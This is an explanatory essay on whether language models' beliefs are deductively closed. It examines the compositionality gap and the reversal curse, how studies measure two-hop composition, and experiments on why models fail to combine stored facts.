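# The compositionality gap and the reversal curse: are language models logically closed believers?

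## What deductive closure means, and how a language model answers a question

A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Someone whose beliefs were closed would never believe two facts and miss a third that they together imply. Philosophers and logicians have long used closed sets of beliefs as a simplified picture of a reasoner, though they know that no person's beliefs are closed. People now apply the same picture to large language models, the neural networks behind systems that answer questions in ordinary language. These models answer many factual questions correctly, so it is natural to say that they know or believe the answers, and to assume that they also know or believe whatever plainly follows from them.

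Two findings cast doubt on that assumption. A model may correctly answer that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono, but still give the wrong name when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The compositionality gap is the share of such combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose separate parts it answers correctly. The second finding is the reversal curse, the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to become more likely to produce A when asked about B. For example, after training on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", a model may be no more likely than before to produce her name when asked who the first woman in space was.

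The compositionality gap and the reversal curse both look like failures of deductive closure. Whether they are, and how bad that would be, depends on what closure requires and how a model answers a question.

### Belief sets and their consequences

Logicians represent a believer by a set B of sentences, the ones she accepts, and write Cn(B) for the set of all logical consequences of B. The set is closed when B = Cn(B), so that nothing follows from B that B lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets three conditions on Cn:

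- Inclusion: B ⊆ Cn(B). Every belief is among its own consequences.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Extra premises never destroy a consequence.
- Iteration: Cn(B) = Cn(Cn(B)). Drawing consequences from consequences adds nothing.

Iteration is the demanding one. A single application of Cn delivers everything, however many steps a person would need to get there.

The definition does not specify which logic to use. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) uses propositional logic, where ψ belongs to Cn(K) exactly when K has members φ₁, …, φₙ such that (φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) → ψ is a tautology. A tautology is a sentence that is true purely because of how "and", "or", "not" and "if" work. Propositional logic is too coarse here because it treats "Tereshkova is the first woman in space" and "the first woman in space is Tereshkova" as two unrelated atoms,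 so neither implies the other. Cn therefore also has to include the rules for identity, the relation that "=" expresses.

In the standard theory of belief change, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, adding a sentence p to a closed set K yields K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). A believer who accepts p immediately believes everything that p implies, alone or together with her old beliefs. If she learns that Tereshkova was the first woman in space, she also believes that the first woman in space was Tereshkova.

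### The two inferences

The reversal curse concerns the symmetry of identity:

a = b, therefore b = a.

Here a is Tereshkova and b is the first woman in space. The inference works only where "is" expresses identity, which requires b to describe exactly one thing. "Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" does not reverse, because other people were cosmonauts too.

The compositionality gap concerns the substitution of identicals:

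performer(Imagine) = Lennon
spouse(Lennon) = Ono
therefore spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Ono.

The notation treats "performer" and "spouse" as functions that each return one person. This is a slight simplification, since Lennon married twice and "spouse" needs a date to identify one person. Each premise answers a one-hop question, which requires a single stored fact. The conclusion answers a two-hop question, which requires combining the two facts. Lennon is the bridge entity. He is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, but the two-hop question doesn't mention him.

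Philosophers of belief are wary of substitution because swapping one name or description of a person for another can make a true belief report false. Ann may believe that Lennon married Ono without believing that the performer of "Imagine" did, since she may not know who performed it. Here, though, the believer also believes that Lennon performed "Imagine", so it only has to combine the two beliefs to conclude that the performer married Ono.

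Symmetry takes one premise, which is logically equivalent to its conclusion. Substitution takes two premises, and its conclusion does not imply them. For example, someone can know that Ono is the spouse of whoever performed "Imagine" without knowing who performed it.

### Which closure?

"Closure" can mean several principles. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) lists seven for knowledge, and three of them, applied to belief, are enough here. Closure under all consequence requires a believer to believe everything her beliefs entail, even if she hasn't noticed the entailment. Closure under believed implication is weaker and requires her to believe ψ if she believes both φ and that φ implies ψ. Closure under logical equivalence requires only that if φ and ψ are equivalent and she believes one, she also believes the other.

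Jago ranks closure under entailment as the strongest condition on his list, from which all the others follow. This ranking holds only if closure applies to premises taken together, so that someone who believes φ and separately believes χ also believes whatever the two jointly imply. Two-hop questions require combining beliefs in this way, but a believer could satisfy a principle that covers one premise at a time without ever doing so.

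A believer who accepts a = b but not b = a violates even closure under equivalence, which is a weak principle. Missing a two-hop question violates closure under all consequence, with pooling. It also violates closure under believed implication, but only if the believer accepts the linking conditional that if Lennon performed "Imagine", then, if his spouse is Ono, Ono is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Rejecting that conditional would be odd, but asking only the two single-hop questions does not check whether the believer accepts it.

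Closure under equivalence has its own critics. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England. William knew that England could avoid war with France (p). He had no concept of nuclear war, so he had no view on whether England could avoid a nuclear one (q). Yet p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), which mentions nuclear war. On their account, William was ignorant of the longer sentence but not of the shorter one. This is a decent counterexample, but it depends on a concept that appears in only one of the two sentences. It doesn't excuse a failure of reversal, because "b = a" contains nothing that "a = b" lacks.

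### How logic ended up with omniscient knowers

Strong closure entered the theory of knowledge largely as a side effect. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, its usual interpretation: an agent knows φ when φ is true in every possible world compatible with her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who cannot see her yard but can hear it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and it may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, which eliminates the two worlds without a hen. She knows there is a hen because that is true in both remaining worlds, but she doesn't know there is a dog because that is true in only one of them.

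If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true. So if φ is true in every world Zoe hasn't ruled out, ψ is too, and by the definition she knows ψ. This argument doesn't depend on her intelligence, her memory or the time she has.

The same result follows from the axioms. Kφ means "the agent knows φ". One rule lets us infer Kφ from any theorem φ, and one axiom is K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). If φ → ψ is a theorem, the rule gives K(φ → ψ). If the agent also knows φ, the axiom gives Kψ. The agent therefore knows every consequence of what she knows, and every tautology, including those too long for anyone to read. This idealisation, for knowledge or for belief, is called logical omniscience.

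Hintikka himself called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something he knows, since he may fail to see that it follows. Jago points to Fermat's Last Theorem, where mathematicians surely learned something when they got the first proof. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give a practical example from security, where an analyst wants to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient adversary would already know the factors. Logicians have responded with weaker notions of knowledge and belief. Some let an agent treat impossible worlds as possible, while others credit her only with what some algorithm can compute.

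In all of these examples, the consequence is many steps from the premises or takes a lot of work to reach, and Hintikka himself wrote that the danger was greatest when the statements were complicated. The two inferences about Tereshkova and Lennon are about as short as inferences get. So the standard case against omniscience doesn't settle whether a competent believer can miss a consequence one step away.

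### Describing, prescribing and predicting

As a description of an agent's actual beliefs, B = Cn(B) is false of every human being, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision calls it an "unrealistic idealization". The philosopher Isaac Levi kept the formalism but took a belief set to contain the sentences an agent is committed to believing, which go well beyond the ones she actually believes. On this reading, a missed two-hop question doesn't refute closure, because an agent can be committed to an answer she fails to give.

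That already sounds like a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* states the simplest version, the logical implication principle: if S's beliefs logically imply A, then S ought to believe A. The principle runs into objections that come in large part from the philosopher Gilbert Harman:

- Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, may have excellent evidence against q. She ought to drop one of her premises, and the principle would have her believe q instead.
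- Every belief implies endless junk. "I am wearing blue socks" implies "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", and filling one's head with such things would be foolish.
- Some consequences have a shortest proof with more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.
- The author of a carefully researched book believes each claim in it, and also has good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere. She reasonably disbelieves the conjunction of her own claims. This is the preface paradox.

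The objections refute the principle as stated, but they do much less to excuse a model that fails on the "Imagine" question. The conclusion is useful because someone has asked for it, and proving it takes one step. The model also isn't revising its beliefs if it keeps giving the same answers to both single-hop questions. The preface paradox excuses the failure slightly, because a conclusion that depends on two premises carries the risk of error in each. If each hop has a probability of 90%, the probability that both are true is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. The paradox doesn't excuse a failure to reverse a fact, because logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.

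Closure also helps predict what a system will do, and this is probably its most important use for anyone who relies on a language model. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional strategy, in which the predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. The predictor starts by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply, then revises downward where circumstances call for it. Harman's junk is not a problem here, because the predictor needs only the implications relevant to what the system is about to do.

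Dennett applies the intentional strategy to chess computers and thermostats as well as people, and he holds that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense. A predictor who relies on closure checks that the system gives the right premises and assumes it will also give the conclusion that follows from them. Her prediction is wrong whenever the system gives the right premises and the wrong conclusion.

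### From question to answer inside a model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that fix how it turns input into output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text x₁, …, xₙ, training lowers the quantity

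−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the positions t in the text. The formula does not mention truth, belief or consistency. A model comes to answer questions about Lennon because good predictions of text about Lennon depend on the facts that such text reports.

Experimenters work out what to put in B by asking the model questions, because it contains no list of sentences that they could inspect and compare with its logical consequences. In practice, "the model believes that Lennon performed 'Imagine'" means that the model gives Lennon's name when asked who performed "Imagine". This test is rough, since a model can pass it by a lucky guess or fail it because the question is awkwardly worded.

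A language model can answer a question using facts stored in its weights during training or facts in the prompt, the text the user supplies. A prompt that states that Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he married Ono gives the model both premises. If the prompt states neither fact, the model has to get from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono using only its weights. Facts in the weights are more like standing beliefs than facts in the prompt are, and both the compositionality gap and the reversal curse concern facts in the weights.

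The model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the lists of numbers that represent the tokens and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. If a model has to answer the two-hop question immediately, with "Yoko" as its first word, it must identify Lennon and use that to identify Ono before writing anything. Latent reasoning means combining facts inside the network like this, without writing out an intermediate step.

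The alternative is for the model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Suppose it first writes that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the text now contains the bridge entity, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question about Lennon's spouse. Developers now train many models to write such reasoning before they answer. With the same weights, a model may therefore fail a question when it must answer immediately and pass it when it can reason in writing first, so one can reasonably ask which performance shows what the model believes.

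To give a model a new belief, experimenters use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This is the closest thing a language model has to the expansion operation K + p, but the two are only loosely similar. Expansion applies Cn by definition, whereas fine-tuning makes the chosen texts more probable, and experimenters have to test whether the reversed sentence, or anything else that follows, also becomes more probable.

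People who rely on a language model cannot test everything. A thousand facts form almost half a million pairs, and even if only a small fraction of those pairs share a bridge entity, the conclusions soon outnumber the facts. Users will therefore check some of the premises and trust the model with the rest. They need to know whether they can count on a model's conclusion when it answers the premises correctly.

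## The compositionality gap: definition and measurement

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions, along with the two one-hop questions that each of them joins. The model gets both hops right on 600 of the 1,000, and of those 600 it gets the joined question right on 360. It has missed 240 joined questions after answering both parts correctly, so its compositionality gap is 240/600 = 40%. If H₁ and H₂ stand for correct answers to the two hops and J for a correct answer to the joined question, the gap is

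P(not J | H₁ and H₂).

The calculation excludes the other 400 questions. A model that doesn't know who performed "Imagine" lacks a premise for inferring whom the performer married, so its failure to answer isn't a failure of closure. The gap is how often someone will be wrong if she checks that the model knows both premises and then assumes it knows the conclusion.

Ofir Press and colleagues measured the gap in 2022, in an experiment described in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025). Press's team asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could state separately. Those models are now several generations old, and the finding matters today mostly because later researchers adopted the measure and reused the questions.

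### One name, several quantities

Later papers use the name for quite different quantities, so their percentages are often not comparable. To see how far apart they can be, suppose the model in the example gets each hop right on 700 of the 1,000 questions (with both right on 600, as before). Suppose it also gets 50 joined questions right where it missed a hop, which brings its total of correct joined answers to 410. The same set of answers then yields five different "gaps":

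| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joined questions missed, out of those with both hops right | 240/600 | 40% |
| The same misses, out of all questions | 240/1,000 | 24% |
| Share with both hops right, minus accuracy on joined questions | 60% − 41% | 19 points |
| Product of the single-hop accuracies, minus accuracy on joined questions | 70% × 70% − 41% | 8 points |
| Single-hop accuracy, minus accuracy on joined questions | 70% − 41% | 29 points |

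Only the 40% figure measures how often the inference fails when the model has both premises, which is what matters for closure. Khandelwal and Pavlick plot this conditional share, although their definition, as worded, better fits the share of all questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) reports the complement, called latent composability, which is the share of joined questions the model gets right when it gets both hops right. A latent composability of 60% is therefore a gap of 40%.

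*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mathematical problems, reports the gap as a share of all problem families, which comes to 33–48% depending on the model. A model can look good on this measure because it knows little. If it knew both hops on only 100 of 1,000 questions and missed all 100 of the joined questions, its gap would be only 10%.

The difference in the third row comes from *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on tasks that combine a commonsense choice with arithmetic, such as working out which tools in a garage are electrical and then counting them. The difference can be negative. People got both parts right on 78.9% of the tasks and the combined task right on 82.8%, a gap of about minus 4 points. No one saw a task together with its own parts, so the human figure combines answers from different people and does not show whether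 any one of them drew the inference.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other, and compared accuracy on the pairs with the product of the accuracies on each problem alone. The product is the right benchmark if success on one problem is independent of success on the other. That assumption is less reasonable for facts about the same person than for unrelated maths problems, because a model tends to know several facts about famous people and few about obscure ones. In the example above, the model has both hops right on 60% of questions, compared with the 49% expected under independence, which is why the product form makes its gap look so small.

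*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure of Press and colleagues as the one in the last row, but reports its own results using a stricter version of the conditional share. Measuring a plain drop in accuracy would penalise even a model that always combined the facts it knew, because missing either one of the two facts can make it answer a two-part question incorrectly.

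The results also depend on whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Alazraki and colleagues allowed this and found little or no gap on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions from Press and colleagues. Khandelwal and Pavlick required an immediate answer and found that Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, failed 20% to 100% of the joined questions whose hops it could answer, depending on the type of question. The two results are compatible because only immediate answers require latent reasoning.

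### Unreliable recall makes the gap look larger

A model that answers a one-hop question correctly once may miss it the next time. Suppose a model retrieves each fact 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and composes perfectly whenever it has retrieved both. After it answers both one-hop questions correctly, it must retrieve both facts again to answer the two-hop question. It does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it fails 19% of the time even though nothing is wrong with its composition.

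If a model composes facts perfectly but retrieves each one with probability r, the measured gap is 1 − r². A recall rate of about 77% would produce the whole 40% gap in the example. It would be odd to call these failures violations of closure, because each occurs when the model fails to retrieve at least one premise.

The size of the effect depends on how retrieval errors are distributed across facts. If a model always retrieves nine facts out of ten and never retrieves the tenth, one check separates the known facts from the unknown one, and a perfect composer shows no gap. The problem comes from facts that the model retrieves only some of the time. If it always retrieves half of its facts and has a 50% chance of retrieving each of the others on any attempt, a third of the facts that pass a single check are unreliable, and a perfect composer shows a gap of 31%. If each fact must pass four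 checks, only 6% of those that pass are unreliable, and the gap falls to 6%.

Many of these experiments make the model pick the most probable token at every step, so repeating a question word for word gives the same answer every time. The experimenter therefore has to reword the question to test whether the model's recall is stable.

Yu and colleagues did this for 79 dated historical facts, such as the year in which Bell invented the telephone, with four wordings of each. They counted a joined question only if the model answered every wording of every fact consistently and correctly, and also answered each sub-question on its own. Three of the small models they tested had stability rates of 88–90%, close to the rate in the calculation above. When they dropped the rewording check, leaving only the single check that most studies use, the measured failure rates rose by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage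 points, depending on the model. Between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed the single check depended on a fact that the model did not hold stably.

So unreliable recall inflates the gap, but it doesn't account for most of it in these models. It is harder to say how much real failure remains. On questions that compare two dates, DeepHermes-3 still failed 47% of the time after the stricter check, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and Qwen3-8B never failed. These percentages are based on only 17 to 25 questions per model, and 47% is nine failures out of 19, about the rate expected from random guessing between two answers. The task also has no bridge entity, since the model retrieves two dates and compares them. Yu and colleagues also let the model write up to four sentences of reasoning before answering.

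Recall can be much less reliable than this on obscure subjects. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested small models on the relative positions of 506 British electoral wards, using both a question and its opposite. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right one of three options 71.7% of the time, but got both a question and its opposite right only 48.7% of the time. If the two answers were independent, the expected figure would be about 51% (0.717 × 0.717). A single correct answer on such material is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact.

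Grading errors inflate the gap too. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, a language model reviewed the problem families counted as composition failures and flagged 22–29% of them as grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program could not read. Excluding these lowered the share of composition failures from 33–48% to 24–37%. Yu and colleagues attributed 28% of the 251 failures they examined to similar causes. Some of the remaining failures are hard to attribute to such errors. On one family of maths problems in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem all eight times even when the prompt included the answers to both steps.

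### Shortcuts make the gap look smaller

Shortcuts have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model can answer correctly without working out the year, because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together. It can also answer correctly without using Johansson's name, because "the United States" is a good guess for any question about host countries.

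Shortcuts can make the compositionality gap understate how often a model fails to combine facts. Suppose a model combines the facts on only 20% of the questions whose hops it knows, and a shortcut gives it the right answer on half of the rest. It then answers 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% of these questions correctly, so its gap is 40%, even though it fails to combine the facts on 80% of them. A model that always combines the facts it recalls, but recalls each one only 77% of the time, would have about the same gap.

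Yang and colleagues checked whether the first entity and the answer in earlier test questions appear together in training texts. For each of the 8,693 questions in Compositional Celebrities, a set from Press and colleagues, they searched Dolma, a public collection of training texts, for documents that contain both. They found at least one for 85.3% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country, or its latitude or longitude. Of the 1,278 questions with no such document, 372 ask for the Urdu name of the country, presumably because English pages about actors seldom contain Urdu words.

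A single document among billions is enough to count a question as exposed, and a model probably learns little from one mention. The 85.3% is therefore not the share of questions that models actually answer by shortcut, but it does mean that a correct answer in that dataset is poor evidence of composition.

### The test of Yang and colleagues

To get better evidence, Yang and colleagues built a new dataset, SOCRATES. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and paired those that share a bridge entity. They kept pairs in which each fact is probably well known but nobody is likely to have written down the combination. They left out facts that change over time, such as who runs a company, and relations that often have several correct answers, such as a person's children. They also removed questions whose bridge entity is easy to guess from a name, as with the country of the University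 of Washington. For questions about the host country of an event in someone's birth year, they required the host country to differ from the person's own, which rules out the Johansson example.

This left about 100,000 questions. The researchers searched roughly 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and discarded every question whose first entity and answer appear together in any document, under any of their recorded names. About 32,000 questions remained. Most had a year as the bridge, so the researchers removed many of these, leaving 7,232 questions of 17 types.

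They tested 41 models from nine families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2024 but have since been overtaken. They told the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) to fill in a blank without explanation, and discarded any correct answer in which the model had first written out the bridge entity. To catch guessing, they also asked each question with specific information removed, such as by replacing a person's name with "the person". They excluded the question if the model gave the right answer to both versions.

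The results for the two best models, as the share of joined questions answered correctly when both hops were correct, were:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

In the remaining questions, the bridge is a city (33 questions) or a university (58), too few to support a separate conclusion. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

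The overall figures imply gaps of about 92%, but they almost entirely reflect year questions, which make up 96% of the total. If country and year questions counted equally, GPT-4o's gap would be about 55%. The difference between the two types is more informative than any overall percentage, because the models usually combine facts linked by a country but almost never combine facts linked by a year.

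Yang and colleagues asked each one-hop question only once, in one wording, so their design doesn't rule out unreliable recall as the cause of the failures on years, but their other results nearly do. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning first, it got 92.8% of the joined questions right, which required retrieving both facts again. If recall is as reliable without writing, it explains only about 7 points of a 92-point gap. Retrieval is probably easier when the model writes out each step, but retrieving a fact in the middle of a two-hop question, without the bridge entity written out, is a large part of latent composition.

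The high score on countries is more open to doubt because it comes from at most 166 questions, 101 of which ask for the national anthem of the country where some university is based. Yang and colleagues tested the result by also discarding every question whose first entity and answer appear together on a web page that Google Search can find. Composability fell by an average of only 3% in relative terms. Only five models had 30 or more questions left after this check, but the small drop makes it less likely that the models had simply seen the answers in training.

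Better evidence that models sometimes compose comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers have published its full training data in order. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. They followed 110 questions for which the model got both hops right at some point in training and never seemed to be guessing. It got the joined question right at some point for 13 of them, and for 12 of those only after it had learned both hops. The numbers are small, but the model cannot have gotten these questions right by having seen the two entities together.

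Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters, and models scored about three times as high on it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) cites this difference as a sign that much of the apparent reasoning ability of models is illusory. That conclusion is probably right in direction, but the factor of three isn't a precise measure of the effect of shortcuts, because the comparison changed both the questions and the scoring rules. Entities that never appear together in 4.8 billion documents are also probably more obscure than average, which could make the filtered questions harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

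The guessing filter makes the reported scores somewhat too low. It removes correct answers that the model would have guessed anyway, even when the model did combine the facts, while keeping all the wrong answers. Nobody has measured the size of this bias, but it is very unlikely to be large enough to explain the low score on questions involving years.

### What a clean test needs

To measure composition alone, a test has to control for both recall and shortcuts. The experimenter should ask each one-hop question several times, in different wordings, and count a two-hop question only if the model gets every version of both hops right. If recall is still imperfect, she can estimate the recall rate, r, and compare the measured gap with 1 − r², the gap a model that composes perfectly would show.

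She should also use questions whose first entity and answer never appear together in the training data. Outsiders can verify this fully only for models with public training data, such as OLMo. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoid the problem by teaching models synthetic facts, though they warn that a model may then fail because it learned the facts in an unusual way.

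Finally, the test needs a guessing baseline, because even a model that ignores half the question will sometimes be right. Yang and colleagues obtained one by removing the name. Balesni and colleagues used a baseline that doesn't depend on the model's final answer, comparing the probability the model gives to the correct answers with the probability it gives to the same answers shuffled among the questions. If the two are equal, the model's probabilities don't reflect which answer belongs to which question, even if it gets a few right.

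Neither of the two most careful studies here meets all of these conditions. Yu and colleagues reworded their one-hop questions, but they asked about famous events that many timelines list together, such as the moon landing and the invention of the telephone. Yang and colleagues controlled for guessing and for entities that appear together, but they asked each hop only once. They had already written four wordings for each kind of fact and picked one at random for each question, so asking all four would have required little more than extra queries.

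## Why a model can hold two facts and fail to combine them

Balesni and colleagues used synthetic facts to test whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately. They invented 693 triplets, each with two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two one-hop questions and the two-hop question, which was answered once immediately and once with a chain of thought. These two-hop answers gave the model worked examples of the inference. For the remaining 243, the data included only the one-hop questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test. They wrote 30 paraphrases of every question so that the model would learn the fact and not just one wording of it, and they put the two facts of each triplet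 in separate documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 examples.

All four models answered the one-hop questions almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but performed at chance level when they had to answer immediately.

Llama and Qwen, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, also did no better than the shuffled-answer baseline. Throughout training, they gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

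Unreliable recall can't explain the result, because the models retrieved both facts when they reasoned in writing about questions they had never seen. Their near-perfect one-hop scores are weaker evidence, since that test reused questions from the training data and the scores could partly reflect memorised wordings. The worked examples of immediate answers didn't help. Llama 3 8B stayed at chance with or without two-hop questions in its training data.

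### Two attempts to force the inference

One possible cause is the order of the layers. Earlier research on transformers, the networks behind these language models, suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a model stores Hay's birthplace around layer 10 and Russ's marriage around layer 20. By the time it has identified Hay, the forward pass is past layer 10 and cannot return to it.

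This can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if models store some facts in more than one place. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by controlling where Llama 3 8B could store each fact. They taught it the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and then the two-hop questions while updating every layer. They ran this cycle twice. The model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell slightly on the held-out questions but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at the one-hop questions and at reasoning in writing, which slightly weakens the test, but the model still had many of the facts it needed.

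Their other attempt gave the model direct feedback on the missing step. Ordinary training only corrects the final answer and is indifferent to how the model reached it. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss. L_aux is large when the model's internal state does not identify the bridge entity, and c sets the weight of L_aux. The state was measured at layer 10 of 32, on the last token of the description of the bridge entity (the end of "Imagine" in "the performer of Imagine").

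The model learned to identify the bridge entity perfectly on the training questions, but it failed to do so on the held-out questions, where its answers stayed at chance. It had apparently memorised which bridge entity went with which training question instead of learning to look one up. The researchers acknowledge that the extra term encouraged the model to identify Hay but did nothing to make it use Hay for a further lookup.

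### When the two facts do combine

Llama 3 8B did much better when the researchers put both facts in the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace, and it answered some of the held-out two-hop questions immediately. Inserting a few sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Inserting facts about three other triplets lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the model's probabilities still slightly favoured the right answers.

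Balesni and colleagues count this as successful composition, but their own explanation makes that doubtful. They suggest that when "Showing" comes after "Russ" in a document, training teaches the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. If so, the model can produce Showing without using Hay. Yang and colleagues filtered this kind of shortcut out of their dataset.

The model also succeeded on some questions without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed in random order with those of ten other triplets. Here the model is more likely to be really combining the facts, but the task is easier because attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text, can reach both facts directly in the prompt. The model retrieves nothing from its weights, so this success is little evidence that it can combine standing beliefs.

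The best evidence of latent composition comes from mixing invented facts with real ones. The researchers made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 invented facts that link fictional people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the invented facts alone, then tested it on questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No training text links Nadia to Odersky, so the model can't have learned the answer directly.

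The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. When answering immediately, it got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right, and it gave the right answers far more probability than shuffled ones. If it succeeded only where it knew the real fact, it combined about 31% of the pairs of facts it knew (20/65), which makes the compositionality gap about 69%. This estimate is rough because it comes from dividing one average by another, and results varied a lot between types of entity.

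Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from the original training. Their experiment supports only half of this claim, because in all 17 datasets the invented fact was the first hop and the real fact was the second. The order matters, but they never tested the reverse, in which the model would be taught a new fact about Scala and then asked for it through a description of Scala from its original training.

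### The bridge entity as output and as input

The researchers' explanation starts with what each fact teaches the model to do. When a model trains on "Russ's spouse is Hay", it learns to produce the token "Hay" from the text about Russ. By the end of the forward pass, its internal state only has to make that token probable. When the model trains on "Hay was born in Showing", "Hay" is part of the input at the first layer, and the model learns to get from there to "Showing". So it learns Hay as an output in one fact and as an input in the other.

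The two-hop question does not contain the token "Hay". If the model completes the first lookup, it has an internal state suited to producing "Hay" as the next word. The second lookup needs a state like the one the model has after reading "Hay" in the text. Training on the separate facts never required these two states to be alike, so the second lookup may not be able to use the result of the first.

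Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes out "Hay", which then becomes input in the same form the model saw when it learned Hay's birthplace. Putting both facts in one document also avoids it if the model learns to link Russ directly to Showing.

Balesni and colleagues offer this as speculation, and they say they were surprised that the model could combine an invented fact with a real one. The explanation is probably consistent with that result. Scala appears in a great deal of ordinary text, sometimes as the word to predict and sometimes as the subject of a further fact, and some of that text refers to it only by description. This could have prepared the model to use Scala as a bridge, whereas Hay appeared only in two invented facts.

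### Lookups that come too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two lookups inside models answering questions about real facts, including the question about "Imagine". They studied six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with roughly 7 to 70 billion weights. They discarded any question that a model could still answer after they removed the song or the word "performer" from it, because the model must have been guessing or using a shortcut.

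Their main tool, Patchscopes, takes the model's internal state at one token and one layer and inserts it into a different prompt, which leads the model to describe the entity the state represents. If the model describes John Lennon, the state contained enough information to identify him. The researchers applied Patchscopes at the end of the song's title, where the first lookup should happen, and at the last token of the question, where the answer has to appear.

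The two lookups usually happened in the expected order. On questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 of 40, on average, and the answer at about layer 17. The researchers also blocked attention between the two positions and ran other checks, which showed relevant information moving from the first position to the last in at least 71% of cases in every model.

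The bridge entity was readable from the first position in 46–75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and in 41–78% of those they got wrong despite knowing both hops. The models therefore often identify Lennon but still fail to get to Ono.

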